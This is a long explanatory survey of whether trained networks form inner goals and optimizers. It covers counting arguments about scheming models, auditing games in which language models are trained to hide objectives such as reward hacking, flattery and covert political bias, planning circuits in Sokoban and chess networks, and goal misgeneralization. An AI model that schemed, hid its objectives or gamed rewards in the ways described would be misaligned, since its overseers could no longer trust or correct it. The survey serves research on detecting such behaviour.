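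Orseau and colleagues state their prior, but they simply assume that a system is as likely to be an agent as a device. They put the odds that a triangle heading straight for a balloon was an agent at 940 to one. If only 1% of such systems were agents, those odds would fall to about 9.5 to one.

### Counting the goals that fit

Nobody has surveyed trained networks to find out how many contain inner optimizers, so some researchers have tried to work out from general principles what training will produce. Their best-known argument is about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only because this will help it pursue a different goal later.

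Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, illustrates the argument with three people who all follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ does so because he wants what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal cares about something else but expects punishment if he disobeys. There is only one way to be a Christ, a few more ways to be a Luther, since several copies of the Bible would serve equally well, and a huge number of ways to be a Pascal, who can care about anything. Because the three behave identically, rewards during training can't favour one over another. If we give each possible person equal weight, a model that behaves well is more likely to be a Pascal.

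Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, illustrates the argument with a model that earns rewards for collecting gold coins. The model can behave well without scheming only if it wants the coins, the reward or something closely tied to them. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, as long as it believes that behaving well now will help it get what it wants later. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high rewards.

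Carlsmith doesn't think that training will probably produce a schemer just because schemers outnumber the other models that do well. That inference, which he calls the strict counting argument, treats training as a random draw from all the individual models that do well. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled.

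Even if the argument succeeds, it can't supply the base rate for our test, because it assumes that the model pursues goals and understands its own training. At most, we could use it to estimate what share of such models are schemers, not how many networks contain an inner optimizer.

In 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. They gave the example of a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all functions that give the right answers to those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others. If training picked a function at random from all those that fit the examples, the network would memorize them and fail on everything else. In practice, networks often learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Researchers have shown that the bad solutions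 exist by deliberately training networks that are nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others, but ordinary training avoids these solutions.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate place for a goal that training might fill with almost anything. Like Dennett, they think we attribute goals to a network to summarize its behaviour. They estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming.

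Their example refutes the idea that training draws functions at random. It is weaker evidence about scheming, as Carlsmith pointed out by continuing the story of Bob. Suppose we learn that Bob played golf last weekend, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. We can conclude that he doesn't choose his leisure activities by counting buildings, but we still don't know what he likes to eat. Similarly, the success of neural networks shows that training is more likely to produce some solutions than others, but not whether it is more likely to produce schemers or non-schemers.

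### Weighing goals by simplicity

Hubinger replied to the addition example that the argument should count programs, whereas Belrose and Pope had counted functions. Many programs can compute the same function, and simple functions have more of them than complex functions do. This difference is large enough to reverse the result.

If all programs have the same length *N* and the computer ignores any bits left over after the working part, then an addition program that needs *r* bits can be completed in 2^(*N*−*r*) ways. A program that looks up its answers in a table needs about 14.3 bits for each of the 992 training answers, or roughly 14,200 bits. It also needs *u* bits for its answers to all the other problems. There are 2^*u* ways to fill in those other answers, and each can be completed in 2^(*N*−14,200−*u*) ways, so 2^*u* × 2^(*N*−14,200−*u*) = 2^(*N*−14,200) programs memorize. If addition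 takes 1,000 bits, the programs that add outnumber those that memorize by a factor of more than 2^13,000.

A schemer's freedom to want anything makes no difference, just as the freedom to give any answer to the unseen problems made none. If there are 2^*g* possible goals and each takes *g* bits to specify, the number of goals and the length of each description cancel out. Schemers therefore have the advantage only if the intended goal takes more bits to specify than the features every schemer needs, including concern for the long term.

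Hubinger thinks a schemer's objective will usually be simpler than the intended one. In his simplified picture, a trained model consists of a world model, a procedure for finding good plans and an objective. Every capable model needs the first two, so only the objective differs. The intended objective becomes more complex as we ask for more complicated things, while a schemer can always use the simplest long-term goal available.

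Carlsmith doubts that the saving is large. A schemer also has to understand what its trainers want in order to act accordingly. If every model contains the concept of honesty, for example, an honest model needs only a few extra parameters to point to that concept as its goal. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts, roughly a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to label each one, so pointing to a typical concept should take at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest. In a model with a trillion parameters, this is one twenty-billionth of the total. Scheming may also need extra machinery for deciding when to misbehave, which could cancel the saving.

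Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favours simplicity. If simpler goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, then 50 parameters in a trillion will hardly affect the reward. But if every extra bit halves the probability that training finds a model, as in the program count, 50 bits make the schemer about 10^15 times more probable. Hubinger cites some evidence for treating training like a weighted draw. Researchers compared how likely ordinary training is to find a given solution with how likely that solution is among randomly drawn networks that perform well, and the probabilities were fairly similar. That doesn't show that each extra bit in a written description of a goal halves the probability that training finds a model with that goal.

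Other pressures may favour honest models. A schemer has to work out at each step that good behaviour serves its goal, which takes extra computation, and Hubinger agrees that a preference for fast models would count against scheming. He expects this to help little, because the smallest network that fits the data tends to do poorly on new data, so developers will prefer larger ones. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He notes that even if there were 2^100 schemer goals for each non-schemer goal, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities would overcome the difference, and a very large model may go through a million steps. But training can remove schemers only if they score differently from the alternatives, so even a million steps may not help if both earn exactly the same reward.

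The simplicity argument also has implications for schemers' goals. If training strongly preferred the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with an unrelated goal, such as maximizing the amount of hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. Brown and Young's maze agents give some support to his doubts, since the agents were still attracted to features of their earlier training goals. If goals develop from whatever mattered during training, the order of events matters, and we can't estimate how common schemers are by comparing only finished models.

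Hubinger imagines a model that learns rough substitutes for the intended goal and then comes to understand its training. A small change that made it pursue those substitutes over the long term would immediately improve its behaviour, because it would then have a reason to do whatever its trainers rewarded. Making it care about the intended goal itself would take many smaller corrections. The scenario is plausible, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. He describes avoiding scheming as "some number of bits underwater" and says he doesn't know whether the number is nearer to 10 or 10,000.

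### Which space to count in

More recent critics have returned to the choice of what to count. An online post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, compares the problem to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The post argues that a "random goal", like a "random chord", has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is chosen.

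One reader objected that goals compatible with human happiness would take up a tiny share of almost any space of possible goals. The author replied that almost none of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily, so we need to know about the selection process as well as the space. The author accepts that counting possibilities provides some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how people actually train models.

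Creationists calculate that a random sequence of amino acids would almost never form a working protein. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges thinks predictions of certain doom from AI rest on the same mistake when they emphasize the vast number of possible minds. Developers start from human data and existing models and make changes step by step, much as evolution modifies proteins that already work, rather than drawing minds at random.

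This is a good reply to anyone who counts all possible minds, and it is close to Häggström's reply to Dembski about fitness landscapes. It is less effective against Carlsmith, who counts only models that earn high rewards and points out that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. He asks which of the successful models training is most likely to produce, and the biological comparison doesn't answer that.

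Estimates of how common scheming is remain far apart. If a test for scheming had the same error rates as our test for inner optimizers, a flagged model would have a 1.8% chance of being a schemer under Belrose and Pope's upper estimate of 0.1%. If Hubinger is right that scheming is the default outcome, the chance would be about 95% or more. People who agree completely about the test could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to release the model.

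### Evidence that someone has selected

We might look at what actual models have done instead of counting possible models. Published transcripts include striking examples of apparently purposeful behaviour, but their value as evidence depends on how they were chosen.

The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a net whose mesh is two inches wide. Every fish in the catch is longer than two inches, and the scientist concludes that the sea contains no smaller ones. The catch doesn't support this conclusion, because the net would catch only fish longer than two inches whether or not the sea contained smaller ones. The observation has a probability of one under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is one.

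John Leslie's firing squad is only superficially similar. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. Before they fired, he could expect to die if they were trying to hit him and to live if they had agreed to miss. His survival is much more probable if they had agreed to miss, so it is evidence for a plot. The prisoner could reason that he shouldn't be surprised to be alive because he couldn't have observed his own death, but most people find this unconvincing, and it doesn't change either of those probabilities.

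How much a purposeful-looking transcript tells us about a model depends on how the transcript was selected. Suppose that a model without an inner goal gives a purposeful-looking answer once in 10,000 attempts, while a model with such a goal gives one once in 100. Someone who collects 100,000 answers from either model and publishes the most purposeful will almost certainly find a good example, so the published transcript hardly favours either hypothesis. Eddington's example of a fishing net shows the same selection effect, because a net that can't catch small fish will bring up only large ones whether or not there are small fish in the sea.

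Now suppose she announces a single test beforehand and promises to publish the answer only if it looks purposeful. Its publication is good evidence that the model has the goal, because a purposeful answer was 100 times more likely if it did. This is true even though anyone who reads the answer will see a purposeful one, just as any prisoner who reflects on the shooting must have survived it.

The large collection would also be good evidence if she reported how many of its answers looked purposeful and how she decided which ones counted. We would expect about 10 from the first model and about 1,000 from the second. A single transcript can show that a model is able to do something, which may be reason enough for concern, but it can't show how often the model does it or how many other models would.

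### Models with planted objectives

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating the cases themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and other groups try to discover it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit its reward system (reward hacking) and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that examined the model found the objective.

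Three out of four is encouraging, but the result covers only one model. Teams of people are also hard to assemble, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions and cheating on programming tests. They trained models to show each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described the model as behaving this way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, so each behaviour appears in four models.

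The agent questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another AI model judged any of the ten correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

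Tools for looking inside the models did less well overall but sometimes helped. In models that were trained on documents, had a hidden bias against AI regulation, and had received the weaker training not to confess, ordinary conversation revealed the bias in only 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features raised this to 8, and one that describes the activity in words raised it to 14. The best tools that only sent text to the model and read its replies found the bias in 15.

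One tool produced errors similar to the false alarms in our calculation. It altered a model's internal activity to make the model more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with conversation alone.

These experiments measure sensitivity, the share of real cases that a test detects, which was 90% in our example. Sensitivity depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model that develops a hidden objective by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their models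 may be easier to audit than such a model, because brief extra training on one behaviour tends to leave recognizable traces. Many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, don't require internal search, so finding them is not the same as finding an inner optimizer.

The experiments can't show how common hidden objectives are. The experimenters gave all 56 models a hidden behaviour, so the base rate in this collection is 100%. For the same reason, the success rates don't include a false-alarm rate. Measuring one would require running the agent on models with no planted behaviour and counting how often it reported one. That test would also need a stricter rule than ten guesses, because an agent that has to name ten suspicions will always report something.

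If researchers knew both error rates, they could estimate a base rate by testing ordinary models:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If a survey using our illustrative test flagged 8% of models, the implied base rate would be (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when inner optimizers are rare. At a true base rate of 1%, the test would flag 5.85% of models, but that result would also be consistent with no inner optimizers if the false-alarm rate were 5.85% instead of 5%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, researchers would need to test about 7,600 models that they knew contained no inner optimizer. Experimenters know what they have planted in a model, but not what was already there. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their original model may have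 had its own quirks, which an auditor could find and report correctly without getting credit.

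## Selected or planned: evidence from small networks

All we know for certain about an ordinary trained network is that training selected it. Dembski's critics argued similarly that because natural selection has shaped organisms, a probability calculation that leaves out selection can't show that a designer shaped them.

### The flagellum

Dembski's *No Free Lunch* contains one worked calculation for a biological system, the bacterial flagellum. In one step, Dembski estimates how likely the right proteins would be to arrive in the same place by chance. He assumes that a flagellum needs 50 kinds of protein, with five copies of each, and that ten of the 4,289 proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* could fill each role. If 250 proteins arrive at random, the probability that every one is among the 500 acceptable kinds is (500/4,289)^250, or less than 1 in 10^233.

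Wein (2002), in *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*, a long critique of Dembski's book, objected that such a calculation tests only whether flagella formed by random assembly, which no biologist believes. *Commentary on William A. Dembski's "No Free Lunch"* called this part of the book the most disappointing. Its author had challenged Dembski to do the calculation for the citric acid cycle, which cells use to release energy, and for the mammalian middle ear, but Dembski did neither.

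Dembski ruled out natural selection separately, using Behe's argument that selection could not have favoured a half-built flagellum because the flagellum stops working if it loses any of several parts. But a half-built flagellum could have been useful for something other than swimming. Some flagellum proteins closely resemble those of a needle that certain bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. The needle may have evolved from the flagellum rather than being a surviving intermediate stage, but it still shows that a subset of the parts can be useful. A part can also start as a minor improvement and become indispensable once other parts depend on it.

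These replies don't tell us how probable the flagellum is under natural selection, but neither does the figure for random assembly.

### Does the fitness function contain the answer?

Dembski, who defended the book against Wein in *Obsessively Criticized but Scarcely Refuted* (2002), also argued that the information selection seems to create must already be in the fitness function, the rule that determines which variants leave more offspring. Selection finds a useful structure only if that function leads towards it.

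The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a well-known program that starts with 28 random characters, copies them repeatedly with errors, and keeps whichever copy is closest to the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". It reaches the line within a few dozen generations, although a random string of capital letters and spaces would match it only about once in 10^40 attempts. *Commentary* argues that Dembski made up two of the three steps in his description of the program. But Dembski was right about where the information came from, because Dawkins had typed the target into the fitness function.

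Nature can supply the information without anyone specifying it. Suppose one bacterium in a million has a mutation that protects it from penicillin. Once penicillin has killed the others, every survivor has the mutation, which amounts to about 20 bits of information relative to a random draw from the original population. The bits did come from the environment, as Dembski would say. But moulds made penicillin long before doctors used it, and no one had to know what a protective mutation would look like.

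Dembski could still ask, as with fitness landscapes, why the world has environments in which selection can build useful things step by step. But that question is about the laws of nature, so it belongs to the fine-tuning argument, which lacks a baseline, and the flagellum no longer adds anything to the case for design.

People choose the reward used to train a network, so their intent is not in dispute, but the reward need not contain the method that the network learns. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers gave a network 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. These rewards don't include a solution to any level or a way to find one. If the trained network can plan, it learned to do so from the rewards together with 900,000 levels and two billion steps of practice. It may instead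 have learned a large collection of habits, and success far above chance is not enough to distinguish this from planning.

### Two mice that act alike

Suppose two mice can each see a whole maze from above. The reactive mouse always takes the turn that points most directly at the cheese. The planning mouse traces the possible routes and takes the shortest one that isn't blocked. In every training maze, the turn that points most directly at the cheese also starts the shortest route, so both mice make the same moves and earn the same rewards.

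| Altered maze | Reactive mouse | Planning mouse |
|---|---|---|
| A larger maze of the same kind | Takes the shortest route | Takes the shortest route |
| The cheese is somewhere new, with no misleading turnings | Takes the shortest route | Takes the shortest route |
| The turning that points at the cheese is a dead end | Enters the dead end | Takes another turning |
| Two turnings lead to the cheese, and the one that points at it is longer | Takes the longer route | Takes the shorter route |

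The first two mazes would expose a mouse that had memorized a path, but only the last two distinguish these mice. The tester should record both the mouse's first turn and whether it reaches the cheese, since a reactive mouse may eventually stumble out of a dead end.

The cleanest test uses pairs of mazes that differ by one wall, far from the mouse. If that wall blocks the best route, the planning mouse should change its first move. A mouse whose rule depends only on the nearby squares and the direction of the cheese can't, because those are the same in both mazes.

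Even this test excludes only rules of that kind. A network that sees the whole maze might have learned to recognize the shapes of common dead ends, so researchers also have to examine the network's internal workings.

### Inside a Sokoban network

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this for the Sokoban network with the rewards above. Its training was model-free, meaning it was given no simulator of the game or planning procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

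The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with a number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and found that 59, which they called path channels, store parts of a plan. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. Short-term channels cover about the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves roughly ten to fifty steps away. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

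Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the weights that connect the channels and worked out how the network builds a plan.

1. It places high numbers in the path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent, as the first pieces of possible paths.
2. It extends these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, update each square from its neighbours. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue.
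3. When a path runs into a wall, the network places negative numbers there. The same kernels carry these numbers back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative develop.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each reduces the other's number until only the stronger remains.

In one level, the network built a path backwards from the target. The path went up past a fork, turned right at a wall and then hit another wall. Negative numbers spread back from there to the fork, and the network tried the other branch, which led to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

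They tested this account with several interventions:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what all 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps | The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% |
| Do the same to 37 path channels chosen at random | It fell by 41.3% |
| Do the same to the 37 other channels | It fell by 10.5% |
| Rewrite the path channels to call for a different move | The agent made that move 88.1% of the time |
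| Make negative numbers positive where a path was being erased | The neighbouring part of the path survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they involve the same number of channels. Erasing the path channels did about four times as much damage, so they matter for what they store, not just for how many there are. The result may be weaker for short-term channels because negative numbers there have other uses, such as determining which of two directions is chosen.

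Taufeeque and colleagues' account also helped them improve the network. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on large boards its plans faded before they reached the target. It could solve a zigzag level only up to 15 by 15. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2, it solved the same kind of level up to 25 by 25.

### What the network values

The numbers in the path channels also work roughly like a value function, which estimates how good each move is. Targets produce positive numbers, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network follows the direction with the highest number.

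This learned value function differs from the reward. The reward falls by 0.1 with every step, so it favours short solutions, but the path channels don't record path length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route usually connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by giving the network two partly built plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7. When both plans were two squares short of the target, the network took the longer route. When they left the longer plan three squares short, it took the shorter one.

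They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that it settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network predicts where boxes will end up, builds and discards candidate paths, and chooses between them according to values it learned in training. The conclusion seems fair, although the network doesn't match the textbook picture of an optimizer. The same numbers represent both the plan and its value, and no one has found a separate part that compares finished plans and scores them against a stated objective. Hubinger and colleagues' wording calls for an explicitly represented objective, so someone who insists on it could still object.

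The account also leaves 21 channels unlabelled and does not explain what makes the network leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and plan extension kernels in four more networks that differed only in their random seeds, so this training procedure seems to produce planners reliably. But they studied only one design, which suits a game on a grid because it updates each square from its neighbours, and other designs may learn something else.

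### Finding the plan with probes

Bush and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the same design by another method. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To find the plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto that square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

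The probes showed plans growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Sometimes a plan began with an obvious but impossible route and then switched to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved, as expected if it used the time to search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their network had learned to give itself this extra time by pacing in cycles at the start of a level.

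To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers altered its internal activity to favour the long one, and counted an alteration as successful only if the agent then solved the level by that route. Depending on the layer altered, the success rate was 90% to 99% in the first set of levels and 56% to 81% in the second. Alterations based on untrained probes succeeded at most about 30% of the time, except in one case at 34%.

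Bush and colleagues also gave examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appeared or disappeared, much like the altered mazes for our two mice. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often the agent succeeds.

Probes can pick up activity that merely accompanies a plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues compared the methods on their own network, rewriting the agent-movement channels changed the agent's next move as intended 53% of the time, compared with 21% for interventions using a probe. For box movements, the rates were closer, at 86% and 83%. Probes were enough to show that the network had a plan that affected its moves, but the researchers had to analyze the weights to learn how it built the plan.

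### Looking ahead in chess

An earlier result came from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate tree search over possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker network did not, because simple heuristics were less likely to be enough to solve them.

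They found three kinds of evidence that the network considers its next move but one, counting the opponent's reply as a move:

- They replaced the internal activity for the square where that later move would end with activity from a slightly different position. On average, this reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a fall in its probability from 50% to 13%. The same change on any other square, apart from those with an obvious role, did far less.
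- One component carried information from that later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less.
- A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed only 15% on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which would make it a search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the alternative. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, though the evidence for the seventh was weak.

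The chess network is a less striking case of selection producing a planner than the Sokoban network. It was trained to imitate moves that a tree search had chosen, whereas the Sokoban network was rewarded only for playing well.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then found that the chess network sometimes ranks the right move first in a middle layer but plays another. They collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened. Look-ahead worked much as usual, but the last layers replaced bold moves, often sacrifices, with quieter ones. When they reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

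This complicates the test with the two mice. A network could plan a route around a dead end and still enter it because a learned habit overrode the plan. A network that fails the altered maze may therefore still be able to plan, and finding a planner inside a network doesn't guarantee that its behavior follows the plan.

### Optimization without an agent

The first trained networks that researchers described as mesa-optimizers performed a simple task. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They gave each one example inputs *x* and outputs *y* that followed an unknown linear rule, then had it predict the output for a new input. The rule changed every time and the weights stayed fixed, so the network had to work out the rule from the examples.

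One way to do this is to guess a multiplier *W* and adjust it to reduce the squared error of its predictions. If *W* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent, the usual method for such adjustments, gives

W = (η/N) × the sum of x · y over the N examples

where η is the step size. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the step size is 0.4. The sum is 2 + 8 = 10, so *W* is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the prediction for a new input of 3 is 6. An attention layer can do exactly this calculation by weighting each example's output by how well its input matches the new one. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a trained one-layer network without some of the usual components made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent.

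In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They found that the networks build a temporary model of each sequence and adjust it to reduce its squared error on the items so far, although nobody had explicitly trained them to do this.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a faster method than gradient descent, one that also uses the curvature of the error. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes the experimental evidence for gradient descent as still unclear, and constructs a transformer that uses a formula to compute the best-fitting answer. The method affects whether a network counts as a mesa-optimizer,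 because a network that improves its answer step by step is at least arguably searching, while one that applies a formula finds the minimum without trying any alternatives.

Even if these networks do optimize, they are hardly agents. They set the parameters of a temporary model and output only a prediction. In these experiments, the prediction doesn't affect what comes next, so the network has no consequences to plan for. The Sokoban network, by contrast, plans its pushes based on how they will change the board.

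### The coin at the end of the level

Even a network that clearly pursues something may not pursue what its trainers intended. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left of each level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them for the wrong goal.

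"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" bases its formal definition on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment while a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule does. By this definition, the CoinRun agent counts as goal-directed because it skilfully reaches the end of the level even when it misses the coin. But moving right and jumping over obstacles may need no planning, so competent pursuit of a goal doesn't show that a network searches.

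The agent's success rate can be misleading without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin is often in the way. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive, rather than an attempt to get the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent doesn't represent the coin internally. If so, examining its internal activity would not reveal the intended goal.

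It can also be hard to say which goal replaced the intended one. An agent that runs to the end of a level could be trying to move right or to reach the wall there. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues suggested that the agent had learned to move right, but the critic, a second component that estimates future reward during training, had apparently learned to value a location. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more.

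When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In both cases, running right no longer earned as much reward during training as seeking the coin.

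## Goals in language model agents: behaviour, internal states and stated reasons

Langosco and colleagues could test what the CoinRun agent was pursuing by moving a coin, because the agent had trained on a single game. A language model agent's goal is harder to identify. Its user states the goal in words, and the model may never have trained on that task. The agent reads a description of its situation, usually writes out some reasoning, chooses an action, reads the result and repeats. Taufeeque and colleagues largely worked out from the weights how a Sokoban-playing network chooses its actions, but researchers can't yet do this for a language model agent. They rely instead on what the agent does, what they can decode from its internal activity and what it writes about its reasons.

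### Unwilling or unable

An agent that does badly at a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can give a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring the skills that a task needs. They then calculate how well the model would do if it used those skills fully, and compare this with how well it actually does:

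goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its skills allow − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall. Choosing at random gives 16 cm on average. A model that is slightly inaccurate at measuring blocks could average 17.6 cm if it measured as carefully as it can. If it actually averages 17.2 cm, its score is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. A less accurate model whose best possible average is 17.2 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

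Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
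| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distractions | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All of these |

In the last two tasks, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

When the heights were unknown, the model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%, so repeated measurement was worthwhile. Comparing a 10 cm block with a 9 cm block using one reading of each gives the wrong order about 23% of the time, while averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about 1%.

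To find the best result that a model's skills allowed, Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors when its only task was to estimate the height of one block. They then added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that appeared tallest, and repeated this 10,000 times.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs each for three, four and five blocks. All eight are now several generations old. Most fell short of a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though both seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

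Long conversations can also make language models perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues tested whether conversation length explained the result. They led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do a little worse.

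The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. But a low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the method tests only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model with that goal would measure each block only once. The method also assumes that a model puts more effort into small tasks than large ones. If it made too little effort on the small tasks as well, its measured skill would be too low and its score too high.

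### A key that opens nothing

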